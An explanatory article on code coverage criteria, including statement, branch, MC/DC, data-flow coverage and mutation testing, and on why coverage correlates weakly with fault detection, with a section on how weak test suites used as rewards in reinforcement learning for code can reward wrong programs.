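# Code coverage criteria and their weak link to fault detection

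## Test suites, coverage and rewards for generated code

Code coverage measures how much of a program runs when its tests run. If a program has 200 statements and the tests execute 150 of them, its statement coverage is 75%. Most widely used programming languages have tools that compute coverage, and many companies require some form of it from their developers, as Groce, Alipour and Gopinath noted in *Coverage and Its Discontents* (2014). Coverage does not directly measure whether the tests would catch a mistake, which is what people who look at the figure usually want to know. Developers of language models also need to know this, because they now use tests to score the programs a model writes during training, and a weak set of tests can reward the model for wrong code.

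### One function and two tests

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery and delivers free on orders of 50 or more. A programmer writes this:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total > 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The comparison should be `>=`. A mistake in the code like this one is a *fault*, and the wrong behavior it causes on some input is a *failure*. Here the only input that causes a failure is an order of 50, for which the function returns 5 instead of 0.

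The textbook chapter *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* (2007) defines a *test* as an input, any conditions the run needs, and a way of deciding whether the program passed. This last part is called the *oracle*, and it is often a stored expected output. Test A calls the function with 20 and expects 5, and test B calls it with 80 and expects 0. Both tests pass. A set of tests run together is a *test suite*, so A and B form a suite of size two.

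A third test, with input 50, *triggers* the fault because the function returns 5 and the correct answer is 0. Whether the test also *detects* the fault depends on the oracle. If the programmer took the expected value from the shop's rules, it is 0 and the test fails, which detects the fault. If the programmer ran the function and copied its output, the expected value is 5 and the test passes. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms formally. For a faulty program *f*, a correct program *p* and a test *t*, triggering means output(*f*, *t*) ≠ output(*p*, *t*). Detection also requires that output(*f*, *t*) ≠ oracle(*t*). A suite's *effectiveness* is the share of faults it detects.

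An *adequacy criterion* is a rule that lists the goals a test suite must satisfy to count as sufficient. For example, the statement coverage criterion has one goal for each executable statement, which is met when a test runs that statement. *Coverage* is the fraction of the goals that the suite satisfies. The body of the delivery function has four statements. Test A runs three of them and skips `fee = 0`, so its statement coverage is 75%. Test B runs all four, so the suite of A and B has 100% statement coverage. Both tests ran the faulty comparison, but neither detected the fault.

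A good suite may also fall short of 100% coverage because some statements can never run, such as a sanity check that would fire only if another part of the program were broken. No algorithm can identify all such statements in every program, so people often have to decide which uncovered statements to excuse.

### The search for a sufficient test

In 1972 Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart asked what a test suite must exercise for passing it to show that a program contains no errors. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, describes the two requirements that Goodenough and Gerhart proposed for a test selection criterion. A criterion is *reliable* if a program that passes any one of the suites satisfying it passes all of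 them. It is *valid* if, for every error in the program, some suite that satisfies the criterion can reveal it.

If a criterion were both reliable and valid, passing one suite that satisfies it would prove a program correct. Reliability means that a program that passes one such suite passes them all. If the program contained an error, at least one of those suites would make it fail, because the criterion is valid. Because the program passes them all, it has no error.

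Statement coverage is valid for the delivery function, because a suite with the inputs 20, 50 and 80 satisfies it and reveals the fault (given a correct oracle). It is not reliable, because a suite with only 20 and 80 also satisfies it and misses the fault. Reliability alone is easy to achieve. The criterion "run the function on 20 and on nothing else" is reliable here, since only one suite satisfies it and that suite always passes. Researchers soon recognized that no computable criterion is both valid and reliable. The intuition, given in the textbook chapter, is that knowing a suite is sufficient in this strong sense is as hard as proving the program correct, and someone who could do that would not need the tests. When the theory of adequacy criteria began, Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example that exercising every statement, every predicate (a condition that the program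 checks) or every path is usually not enough.

The surviving criteria are more modest rules, which a tool can check but which carry no guarantee. While writing tests, programmers can treat each unmet goal as a hint. If `fee = 0` has not run yet, for example, they can try a larger order. A later chapter of the same textbook, *Structural Testing*, describes this use as the main practical interest of a criterion. Once the suite exists, programmers or their managers can use the same rule to grade it. Zhu and colleagues write the grade as a function *C*(*p*, *s*, *t*) = *r*, where *p* is the program, *s* its specification, *t* the suite and *r* a number from 0 to 1. Testing can then stop when *r* reaches a chosen pass mark.

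Coverage is more reliable for finding gaps in a test suite than for grading it. If no test runs a statement, the suite cannot detect a fault there. A statement that some test runs may still be wrong, as the delivery function shows, and a coverage grade is based on how many such statements there are. *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* accordingly treats adequacy criteria as indicators of inadequacy, and describes coverage as "a rough proxy measure" for how thorough and effective a suite is.

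### Unknown faults and their stand-ins

Test suites are graded by a proxy such as coverage because the direct measure, the share of a program's faults that a suite detects, can't be calculated. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* that nobody can know the total number of faults, because it includes those that no one has found. The problem is worst when every test passes, since the results alone can't show whether the program is nearly correct or the suite is too weak. A coverage tool still produces a number in that situation, which Groce and colleagues count as one of the great advantages of coverage.

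To find out what the number is worth, researchers need programs whose faults they do know. They can plant the faults or collect them.

Planted faults mostly take the form of mutants. A *mutant* is a copy of the program with one small artificial change, such as an "and" turned into an "or". Richard Lipton proposed the idea in a student paper in 1971, and Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, gathered more than 390 papers about it from the years 1977 to 2009. A tool generates the mutants and runs the suite on the original program and on each mutant. If any test gives a different result on the mutant, the suite detects that mutant (the literature also uses the word "kills"). Here are four mutants of the delivery function, run against tests A and B:

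| Change | Effect on the two tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | input 20 now gives 0 | detected |
| `fee = 5` becomes `fee = 6` | input 20 now gives 6 | detected |
| `>` becomes `>=` | none | survives |
| `return fee` becomes `return abs(fee)` | none, on these or any other inputs | equivalent |

The last row shows an *equivalent mutant*. The fee is always 0 or 5, so taking its absolute value changes nothing and no test could tell the two programs apart. The *mutation score* is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the suite detects, here two out of three, or 67%. Program equivalence is undecidable, so no tool can find every equivalent mutant, and people inspect the surviving mutants by hand.

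The surviving mutant happens to be the repaired program. To detect it, a tester has to add the input 50 and work out what the function should return, which reveals the fault. Mutants are supposed to help in this way. Offutt and Untch state the premise in *Mutation 2000* that if a program has a fault, there will usually be some mutants that a test can detect only by also detecting the fault.

Two assumptions from 1978 support the use of such tiny changes. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write code that is close to correct. The coupling effect holds that tests sensitive enough to detect all the simple faults will also detect most of the complex ones. Offutt's experiments on small programs gave good support to the coupling effect for artificial faults. Tests written to detect mutants with one change also detected over 99% of those with two or three. This doesn't show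 that the tests would detect the mistakes people make. Groce and colleagues also warn that mutants may overstate the value of coverage. Mutation tools spread mutants evenly over a program, usually with at least one per statement, so a suite that executes more statements has a chance at more mutants, but nobody knows whether real faults are spread the same way. Even with this possible bias, a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes that used mutants found only a negligible to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness among suites of the same size.

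The alternative is to collect faults that developers actually made. Just, Jalali and Ernst introduced *Defects4J* (2014) with 357 bugs from five open-source Java programs, and version 3.0.1 holds 854 bugs from 17 projects. For each bug, it supplies a buggy and a fixed version of the program, which differ only by the repair, and the developers' own tests, at least one of which fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. Such a collection has its own bias, since it omits faults that nobody noticed. A bug is included only after somebody has noticed it, repaired it and produced a test that exposes it.

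### A test suite as a reward

Developers of language models also use test suites in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts a task and receives a score. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the task is to write a program, the score usually comes from tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a standard recipe. A test suite whose results are used as the score is a *reward suite*.

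In their setup the policy reads a problem *x* and writes 16 programs for it. Each program *y* then runs on the problem's *K* tests. With *s*ₖ(*y*) equal to 1 if the program passes test *k* and 0 if it fails, the pass rate is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = (*s*₁(*y*) + … + *s*_K(*y*)) / *K*.

The binary reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests the program passes. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 programs pass every test and the reward is binary, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then makes the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less probable.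 The weights depend only on test results, so if one of the four passing programs is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the other three.

When all 16 programs fail, the binary reward gives each a weight of zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Li and colleagues found no reliable gain across three base models from partial credit, which is meant to fix this. With Qwen3-4B, one of the three, the policy trained on pass rates solved 44.2% of the held-out problems on a single attempt, compared with 46.4% for the policy trained on the binary reward.

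Both kinds of reward are currently used for larger tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, has an agent work in an isolated environment, copies the tests in at the end, and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model, partly on 1,000 repository tasks with hidden tests. The reward on these tasks is the fraction of target checks passed, but it drops to zero if any test of previously working behavior fails.

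A *false pass* is an incorrect program that passes every test. Developers have become more cautious about false passes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) included test cases for programming problems among its rule-based rewards and called this approach "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Later, *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) defined the reward relative to an "assumed ideal test suite", and *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) called the reward reliable only when the suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy. Suites in use often don't meet these conditions. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training on code, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited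 tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

A weak test suite makes the same mistake every time, so a wrong program that passes once is rewarded whenever the policy writes it. Errors that varied at random between attempts would tend to average out, and Zhang cites experiments in which training tolerated random flips in up to 15% of verdicts with little loss.

How much it harms a model to reward wrong code that passes weak tests is less clear. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short problems, one with the original tests, about three per problem, and the other with about a hundred generated tests per problem. After 400 training steps, the two versions differed by only 0.20 percentage points on held-out problems. Yet of the 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones, an audit confirmed that about 48% were wrong. The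 models were small and the training run was short, so the effect at larger scale remains unknown.

Someone who builds a reward suite has to evaluate it before the policy has written any programs. The builder usually has a *reference solution*, a program assumed correct for the task, and can measure the suite's coverage on it. In the notation above, *p* is then the reference solution, but the suite will be used to test other programs. Ordinary testing measures coverage on the program being tested, but in both cases the builder needs to know how likely a suite with high coverage is to reject a wrong program.

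## Line, branch and condition coverage computed on one example

A coverage figure depends on what the tool counts. Most tools count lines or statements, but some count the outcomes of decisions, or the values of the conditions inside them. The same tests can score 100% on one count and 50% on another. A new rule at the shop gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Members now get free delivery if their order is large or they have a coupon:

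```python
def delivery_fee(member, large, coupon):
    fee = 5
    if member and (large or coupon):
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The inputs `member`, `large` and `coupon`, which we call *a*, *b* and *c*, are each true or false. The decision is *a* and (*b* or *c*). We write each test as the values of *a*, *b* and *c* in order, so TFT is a member with a small order and a coupon.

### How a tool computes the percentage

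A coverage tool usually *instruments* the program, which means that it adds probes that record which parts run. For statement coverage, the instrumented function could look like this:

```python
def delivery_fee(member, large, coupon):
    hit(1); fee = 5
    hit(2)
    if member and (large or coupon):
        hit(3); fee = 0
    hit(4); return fee
```

The tool runs the tests, collects the numbers that `hit` recorded, and divides the count of distinct numbers by four. Test FFF records 1, 2 and 4, so its statement coverage is 75%. Test TTF records all four. To measure branch coverage, the tool also needs a probe for the false outcome of the `if`, which has no statement of its own. For the more detailed criteria, it must record every condition's value each time the program reaches the decision.

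Probes change the program, and in safety-critical work developers have to show that the change neither hides nor introduces an error. They usually do this by running the same tests with and without the probes and comparing the results, according to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation software. The coverage figure also depends on whether the tool counts source code or the machine code compiled from it, since one source statement can become several machine instructions. The tutorial cites an estimate by the testing author Boris Beizer that a suite with 100% statement coverage of the source may cover 75% or less of the compiled statements.

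Line coverage and statement coverage differ when a line holds more than one statement. Suppose the programmer puts the whole `if` on one line:

```python
    if member and (large or coupon): fee = 0
```

The body now has three lines but still four statements. Test FFF reaches all three lines, so line coverage is 100%, but `fee = 0` never runs, so statement coverage stays at 75%.

Test TTF alone achieves full statement coverage, but it would also pass if the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and`. Hayhurst and colleagues give a similar example and quote Glenford Myers, who wrote a classic textbook on testing, as saying that statement coverage is "generally considered useless". They would treat it as a bare minimum.

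### Decisions and conditions

The stricter criteria apply to the parts of the expression in the `if`. A *condition* is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" in it, such as `member`. A *decision* is a whole expression built from one or more conditions. The table gives a smallest test suite that meets each criterion for the delivery function.

| Criterion | What the tests must do | A smallest suite |
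|---|---|---|
| Statement | run every statement | TTF |
| Branch (decision) | make every decision true and false | TTF, FTF |
| Condition | make every condition true and false | FTT, TFF |
| Condition/decision | satisfy branch and condition coverage together | TTT, FFF |
| Modified condition/decision (MC/DC) | also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | TTF, FTF, TFF, TFT |
| Multiple-condition | try every combination of condition values | all eight |
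| Path | follow every route from entry to exit | TTF, FTF |

People often use "branch coverage" and "decision coverage" interchangeably, and for this function they are the same. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that the aviation definition of a decision is wider and includes a true-or-false expression on the right-hand side of an assignment, where the program does not branch.

Branch coverage requires two tests because the decision has two outcomes. The suite in the table, TTF and FTF, changes only *a*. If a programmer forgot about order sizes and coupons and wrote `if member:`, the code would pass both tests.

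Condition coverage does not guarantee branch coverage, although it sounds stricter. The simplest counterexample is the decision "*a* and *b*" with the tests TF and FT. Each condition is true once and false once, yet the decision is false both times. In the delivery function, the tests FTT and TFF give all three conditions both values, so condition coverage is 100%. The decision is again false both times, so branch coverage is only 50% and `fee = 0` never runs.

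This counterexample assumes that every condition has a value in every test. But Python and C stop evaluating a decision once its outcome is settled, so they never evaluate *b* in "*a* and *b*" when *a* is false. A tool that counts only evaluated conditions would record *b* as false in test TF and record no value for *b* in test FT. To record *b* as true, the tester has to add TT, which also makes the decision true. Two tools with different conventions can therefore report different condition coverage for the same run.

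Requiring both kinds of coverage rules out the counterexample, but a suite that satisfies both can still be weak. The tests TTT and FFF make each condition, and the whole decision, true once and false once. They would also pass if the programmer had written "*a* or *b* or *c*", "*a* and *b* and *c*", or any one of the three conditions alone.

### Isolating each condition

MC/DC requires evidence that each condition matters. For every condition, the suite must contain two tests that differ only in that condition and give different outcomes. The four tests in the table contain such a pair for each:

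| Condition | Pair of tests | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| *a* (member) | TTF and FTF | true, false |
| *b* (large order) | TTF and TFF | true, false |
| *c* (coupon) | TFT and TFF | true, false |

Three tests are not enough. They form exactly three pairs, and each of the three conditions needs its own pair. But the decision has only two possible outcomes, so at least two of the tests must have the same outcome, and that pair cannot show the effect of any condition. In general, a decision with *n* different conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests under this definition.

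Multiple-condition coverage needs 2ⁿ tests for n conditions, which is eight here and soon becomes impractical. An exercise by Hayhurst and colleagues uses a decision with 36 conditions. Testing every combination at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC would need 37 tests. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) presents MC/DC as a way to get many of the benefits of testing every combination, with a number of tests that grows only linearly with the number of conditions.

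With fewer tests, some wrong decisions go undetected. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* examines which coding errors an MC/DC suite would expose. Such a suite usually catches a wrong operator, such as "or" for "and", and most cases where the programmer used the wrong variable, unless the two variables have the same value in every test. Whether it catches misplaced parentheses is less predictable. If the programmer writes "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", anyone with a coupon gets free delivery, member or not. The suite TTF, FTF, TFF, TFT achieves full MC/DC even on this wrong program, but every test gives the expected result because none tries a non-member with a coupon.

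A tester could have caught this fault by luck, by choosing FFT instead of FTF. The suite would still satisfy MC/DC, since TFT and FFT differ only in *a*. FFT represents a non-member with a coupon, which triggers the fault. Both suites have four tests and the same coverage, but only the one with FFT detects the fault.

The way the programmer arranges the logic also changes how many tests MC/DC requires. Suppose the decision is split in two:

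```python
    qualifies = large or coupon
    if member and qualifies:
        fee = 0
```

The function behaves as before, but now three tests, TTF, FFT and TFF, satisfy MC/DC for each of the two shorter decisions. Hayhurst and colleagues use a split of this form to show that covering the parts of a decision is not the same as covering the whole. The missing test is TFT, in which a member's small order qualifies only because of a coupon. Without it, a version of the function that ignored coupons would pass all the tests. The same suite can therefore have different coverage on equivalent programs, because coverage depends on how the program is written.

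### Paths and unreachable code

A *path* is a route through a program from start to end. The delivery function has two, one that runs `fee = 0` and one that skips it. Two `if` statements in a row make up to four paths, and ten make up to 1,024, although two tests may be enough to cover all the branches.

Loops make the number of paths unmanageable. Suppose another function loops over a basket to add up the prices, with an `if` inside the loop for discounted items. A basket with *n* items can take 2ⁿ paths, because each item is either discounted or not. With a limit of 20 items, there are 2,097,151 paths, counting the empty basket. With no limit, there are infinitely many, so no finite test suite can run them all. Some paths may also be impossible to execute. If two `if` statements in a row test the same unchanged condition, the program can never take the true branch of one and the false branch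 of the other.

Running every path, where that is possible, still guarantees little. The original delivery function, with `>` where `>=` belonged, has only two paths, and the inputs 20 and 80 run both. Its decision is a single condition, so those two inputs satisfy every criterion in the table and miss the fault. Hayhurst and colleagues warn of this problem using an example with a limit of 5,000. The inputs −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC, but a program with the limit set to 500 would also pass those tests. They recommend testing at the limit and slightly to either side of it, which none of these criteria requires.

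Unreachable code limits how high any coverage figure can go. If 10 of a program's 200 statements can never run, no test suite can exceed 95% statement coverage, so a team can meet a 100% target only by removing or exempting those statements. Some unreachable code should be removed. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, for example, found a function in a NASA science satellite's control software that limited the strength of certain commands but that nothing called. The function was unnecessary because another part of the program already applied the limit. Other uncovered code was worth keeping, such as a handler for invalid operating modes, which the testers reached by forcing the error.

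MC/DC can also be unattainable even when every statement is reachable. The decision "(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*)" is logically the same as "*a* and (*b* or *c*)", but the aviation definition counts each appearance of *a* as a separate condition, so no test can change one *a* and hold the other fixed. Hayhurst and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the definition less literally, allowing other conditions to change too if analysis of the logic shows that they could not have affected the outcome.

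### What aviation guidance asks for

According to Groce and colleagues, statement and branch coverage are the only measures in wide use among programmers, and MC/DC is the only other one with significant adoption. MC/DC owes its adoption to aviation. In 1992 RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178B, which sets objectives for developing and checking airborne software based on how much harm a malfunction could do. The levels range from A, for software whose misbehavior could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

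Structural coverage, which is coverage of the code rather than the requirements, is first required at level C, in the form of statement coverage. Level B adds decision coverage and level A adds MC/DC. The successor, DO-178C, published in December 2011, keeps these steps, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. The target at each of these levels is 100%.

MC/DC is not strictly a legal requirement for aircraft, though people often describe it as one. In the US, the FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls DO-178C an acceptable means of showing compliance and allows others. A developer who chooses DO-178C should meet every objective for the software's level, including MC/DC at level A. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also permits an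 alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

The order of work matters as much as the percentage. Developers first write tests from the requirements, which state what the software should do, and check that every requirement has tests. Only then do they measure how much of the code those tests ran. When they find a gap, they have to work out why it is there. Hayhurst and colleagues list the explanations that DO-178B recognizes:

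- the tests are incomplete;
- the requirements are incomplete;
- the code is dead and serves no purpose;
- the code is deactivated, for example because it belongs to a different configuration.

Developers are not allowed to write the missing tests just by reading the uncovered code. RTCA gives two reasons in explanatory material that the tutorial quotes. A tester who works from the code tends to take its actual output as the expected result, like the programmer who copied the 5 from the faulty delivery function. And if the developers forgot to implement a requirement, there is no code to base the missing test on. RTCA also specifies that exercising code means both running it and comparing its behavior with the corresponding requirement.

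Used this way, coverage is a check on the tests and the requirements. According to RTCA's material, it should help establish how thorough the requirements-based testing was and show that the software has no unintended functions. Tests written from requirements can easily miss code that matches no requirement, and a coverage tool will reveal it. MC/DC in particular is meant to give confidence that each condition in each decision has the proper effect. Under the guidance, 100% MC/DC does not count as proof that the software is correct.

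### The cost of MC/DC

Many aviation developers have doubted that MC/DC is worth the expense. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report a 1999 industry survey in which more than 75% of respondents found the requirement difficult to meet and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. These are practitioners' opinions, and they do not separate the cost of MC/DC from what branch coverage would have cost anyway.

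The difference may often be small in real code. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce figures for five level A avionics units from 1995, which contained 20,256 true-or-false expressions. About 81% had a single condition, for which branch coverage and MC/DC require the same two tests. Only 42 had more than 15 conditions, though two of those had at least 36.

Dupuy and Leveson measured the effort of coverage testing on the satellite's attitude control software, which had about 6,000 lines of C. They first tested it against its specification, then measured coverage and added tests until they had filled the gaps. The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than decision coverage, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. The programmers had kept decisions simple by replacing compound ones with nested `if` statements, which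 Dupuy and Leveson considered more prone to error.

The extra work found faults that the earlier tests had missed. The most important involved the satellite's solar paddles. An old version of the program recorded their state as 0 or 1, and a later version used four bits, one for each paddle. Some of the code still compared the state with 1, so it used the wrong mass distribution for the satellite when all four paddles were open. The error was too small to notice in simulation. The testers found it because they could not make the condition true when the paddles were open.

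Dupuy and Leveson concluded that the additional tests were worthwhile and that a weaker criterion would not have been enough. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. They acknowledge that decision coverage could also have exposed the paddle fault, although they attribute this to the form of that particular decision. The problem that only MC/DC revealed would have caused no damage. They studied a single program and did not compare the coverage work with the same time spent on more tests from the specification. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied larger Java programs, using mutants as the faults, and found that stronger forms of coverage were no more informative about a suite's effectiveness than statement coverage.

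## Data-flow criteria and which criteria imply which

Line, branch, condition and path coverage depend on the route a program takes through its code, not on what happens to a value after the program computes it. In *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, Rapps and Weyuker (1985) proposed criteria that track how values are used. The usual case for statement coverage is that nobody should feel confident about code that no test has run. Rapps and Weyuker extended it, arguing that nobody has reason to trust a computation if no test has used its result.

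### Definitions and uses

Suppose the shop drops its membership rule and lets customers collect their orders for free:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, pickup):
    fee = 5             # line 1
    if total >= 50:     # line 2
        fee = 0         # line 3
    if pickup:          # line 4
        return 0        # line 5
    return fee          # line 6
```

A *definition* of a variable is a place where the program gives it a value. Lines 1 and 3 define `fee`, and the call to the function defines `total` and `pickup`. A *use* is a place where the program reads the value. Rapps and Weyuker call a use a *c-use* if the program computes something from the value or outputs it, as line 6 does with `fee`. They call it a *p-use*, where "p" stands for predicate, if the program reads the value to choose a branch, as lines 2 and 4 do. Each outcome of the decision counts as a separate p-use.

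A *definition-use pair* joins a definition to a use that it can reach, which means that some route leads from one to the other without redefining the variable on the way. The delivery function has six:

| Variable | Definition | Use | Tests that exercise the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee` | line 1 | line 6 | small order, delivered |
| `fee` | line 3 | line 6 | large order, delivered |
| `total` | the call | line 2, true | any large order |
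| `total` | the call | line 2, false | any small order |
| `pickup` | the call | line 4, true | any collected order |
| `pickup` | the call | line 4, false | any delivered order |

Two tests, a large order that the customer collects and a small order that the shop delivers, are enough for full branch coverage. They exercise every pair except the one from line 3 to line 6. In the large-order test, line 3 sets `fee` to 0, but the function returns from line 5 without using it. If the programmer had typed `fee = 2` on line 3, both tests would still pass and the shop would charge 2 to deliver large orders.

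### All-defs, all-uses and all-du-paths

*All-defs* coverage requires the tests to exercise at least one definition-use pair for each definition. *All-uses* coverage requires them to exercise every definition-use pair, by any route. *All-du-paths* coverage requires them to follow every *du-path*. A du-path is a route from a definition to a use that neither redefines the variable along the way nor visits the same point twice, except that a route to a c-use may end where it began. The ban on repeated visits keeps the number of routes finite when there is a loop between the definition and the use.

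For the delivery function, two tests satisfy all-defs: a small delivered order and a large delivered order. All-uses needs a third test, with a collected order of any size. All-du-paths needs four tests, because the value of `pickup` can reach line 4 either through line 3 or by skipping it, and each route must be tested with both outcomes.

Rapps and Weyuker illustrate the benefit with a program that computes square roots by halving a step size on each pass through a loop. Two statements are in the wrong order, so the program stores a wrong intermediate value that it uses only if the loop runs again. A suite with full branch coverage may run these statements only on the last pass, so the program still prints the right answer. All-defs coverage requires a test in which a later pass uses the wrong value.

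*An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1988) describes a fault found with ASSET, a tool that measures data-flow coverage of Pascal programs. Frankl and Weyuker were testing a function that searches a text for a pattern. They searched "The quick brown fox" for "quick" and then for "quack". These two tests took every branch and satisfied all-defs, but ASSET listed several definition-use pairs that they had not exercised. One of these pairs is exercised only when the function reports a match immediately after finding that two characters differ, which can happen only if the pattern is empty. Frankl and Weyuker tried an empty pattern, and the function wrongly reported that it first appeared at position 2. Any suite that satisfies all-uses on this function has to include a test with an empty pattern.

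### The subsumption hierarchy

Criterion A *subsumes* criterion B if, for every program, every test suite that satisfies A also satisfies B. Rapps and Weyuker worked out this relation for their own criteria and the older ones. All-paths coverage subsumes all-du-paths, which subsumes all-uses, which subsumes branch coverage, which subsumes statement coverage. All-uses also subsumes all-defs.

The least obvious link is that all-uses implies branch coverage. Rapps and Weyuker exclude decisions that contain no variables, so every decision reads at least one variable, say *x*. They also assume that the program gives *x* a value on some route to the decision. The last definition of *x* on that route forms a definition-use pair with each outcome of the decision. A suite that satisfies all-uses exercises all of these pairs, which it can do only by taking every outcome, so it has full branch coverage.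 Branch coverage does not imply all-uses, since two tests covered every branch of the delivery function and missed a definition-use pair.

All-defs and branch coverage are *incomparable*, meaning neither subsumes the other. The same two tests achieve branch coverage but not all-defs, because they never use the 0 from line 3. Tests with one small and one large order, both delivered, satisfy all-defs but never take the branch for collected orders. They also never run `return 0`, so all-defs does not subsume statement coverage either.

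Rapps and Weyuker at first expected all-defs to be stronger than branch coverage. When they found that it was not, they looked for a criterion that subsumed both but required fewer tests than all-uses. Their solution, all-p-uses/some-c-uses, requires tests to cover every pair that ends in a decision. If a definition has no such pair, the tests must cover at least one of its c-uses instead.

Neither MC/DC nor all-uses implies the other. Two tests cover every path of the membership version of the delivery function, and therefore satisfy all-uses, but MC/DC requires four. In the version with `pickup`, every decision has a single condition, so MC/DC requires no more than branch coverage and can miss a definition-use pair.

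### Infeasible paths

Rapps and Weyuker defined their criteria on a graph of the program, which can contain paths that no input makes the program follow. If a loop counts from 1 to 5, for example, the graph contains a path that sets the counter to 1 and leaves the loop at once, so there is a definition-use pair from the initial value to the loop's exit. The program always runs the loop five times and never exercises this pair, so no test suite can satisfy all-uses, even one that includes every possible input.

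Frankl and Weyuker repaired the criteria by requiring only the pairs and du-paths that some input can exercise. Each repaired criterion can therefore be satisfied for every program. But no algorithm can always determine whether some input can exercise a given pair, so no tool can always determine whether a suite satisfies a repaired criterion.

The repair also breaks parts of the hierarchy. The proof above assumes that some definition can reach the decision, but the only definition of a variable may be in code that never runs. If the language lets a program read a variable before assigning it a value, the decision then depends on whatever is in memory. Both outcomes may be possible, but neither belongs to a feasible pair, so the repaired all-uses criterion does not require them. Frankl and Weyuker proved that the repaired criterion still implies branch coverage if every p-use that can occur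 has a definition that can reach it. They advised testers to look for uninitialized variables and to check branch coverage separately if a program might contain them.

The repair weakens all-du-paths even more, and it can do so in a correct program. Suppose a function receives `pickup`, runs a loop that always repeats five times, and then branches on `pickup`. A path through the loop visits the loop's test more than once, so it is not a du-path. The only du-paths from the call to the branch skip the loop, and the program can never follow them. The repaired all-du-paths criterion therefore requires nothing for `pickup`, while the repaired all-uses criterion still requires both outcomes of the branch. Frankl and Weyuker give a program of this kind in which one test satisfies the repaired all-du-paths criterion but leaves a reachable statement unexecuted, so the repaired criterion does not subsume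 even statement coverage.

### Subsumption and fault detection

The hierarchy does not rank the criteria by how well they detect faults. Suppose a function uses a lookup table to negate its argument *x* when *x* is below 0, and otherwise returns it unchanged. One table entry is wrong, so the function fails only at *x* = −7. The suite {−7} runs every statement and detects the fault, while the suite {−3, 3} achieves branch coverage, which subsumes statement coverage, but misses it.

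Subsumption only determines which suites count as sufficient. Every suite that satisfies branch coverage also satisfies statement coverage, but the suites that detect a given fault may be anywhere among those that satisfy statement coverage. Zhu and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Frankl and Weyuker that a criterion can subsume another and still be worse at detecting faults, even if testers choose inputs at random from those that meet its requirements. Guaranteeing that the criterion is no worse requires a stronger relation, which Frankl and Weyuker call "properly covers".

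Hong Zhu, the survey's lead author, later proved that subsumption does help when testers write tests without regard to the criterion and use it only to decide when to stop. For example, two testers might draw the same random tests in the same order, with one stopping at full statement coverage and the other at full branch coverage. The second tester cannot stop earlier, because a suite with full branch coverage also has full statement coverage. The second suite therefore contains every test in the first and detects every fault the first detects, and only its extra tests can detect more.

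### Weyuker's axioms

In 1986 Elaine Weyuker took a different approach to comparing criteria and listed properties that any adequacy criterion should have. Zhu and colleagues summarize them:

- For every program, some suite satisfies the criterion.
- The criterion does not always demand every possible input.
- Adding tests to a sufficient suite leaves it sufficient.
- The empty suite is never sufficient.
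- Two programs may need different suites even if they behave alike or have similar code.
- Testing a whole program adequately does not guarantee that its parts are adequately tested, or the reverse.

Some of these axioms changed how researchers defined criteria. The original data-flow criteria violated the first, which led to Frankl and Weyuker's repair. The original definition of mutation adequacy violated the third because it required the program to pass every test, so adding a test that the program failed made a sufficient suite insufficient. Weyuker suggested dropping that requirement.

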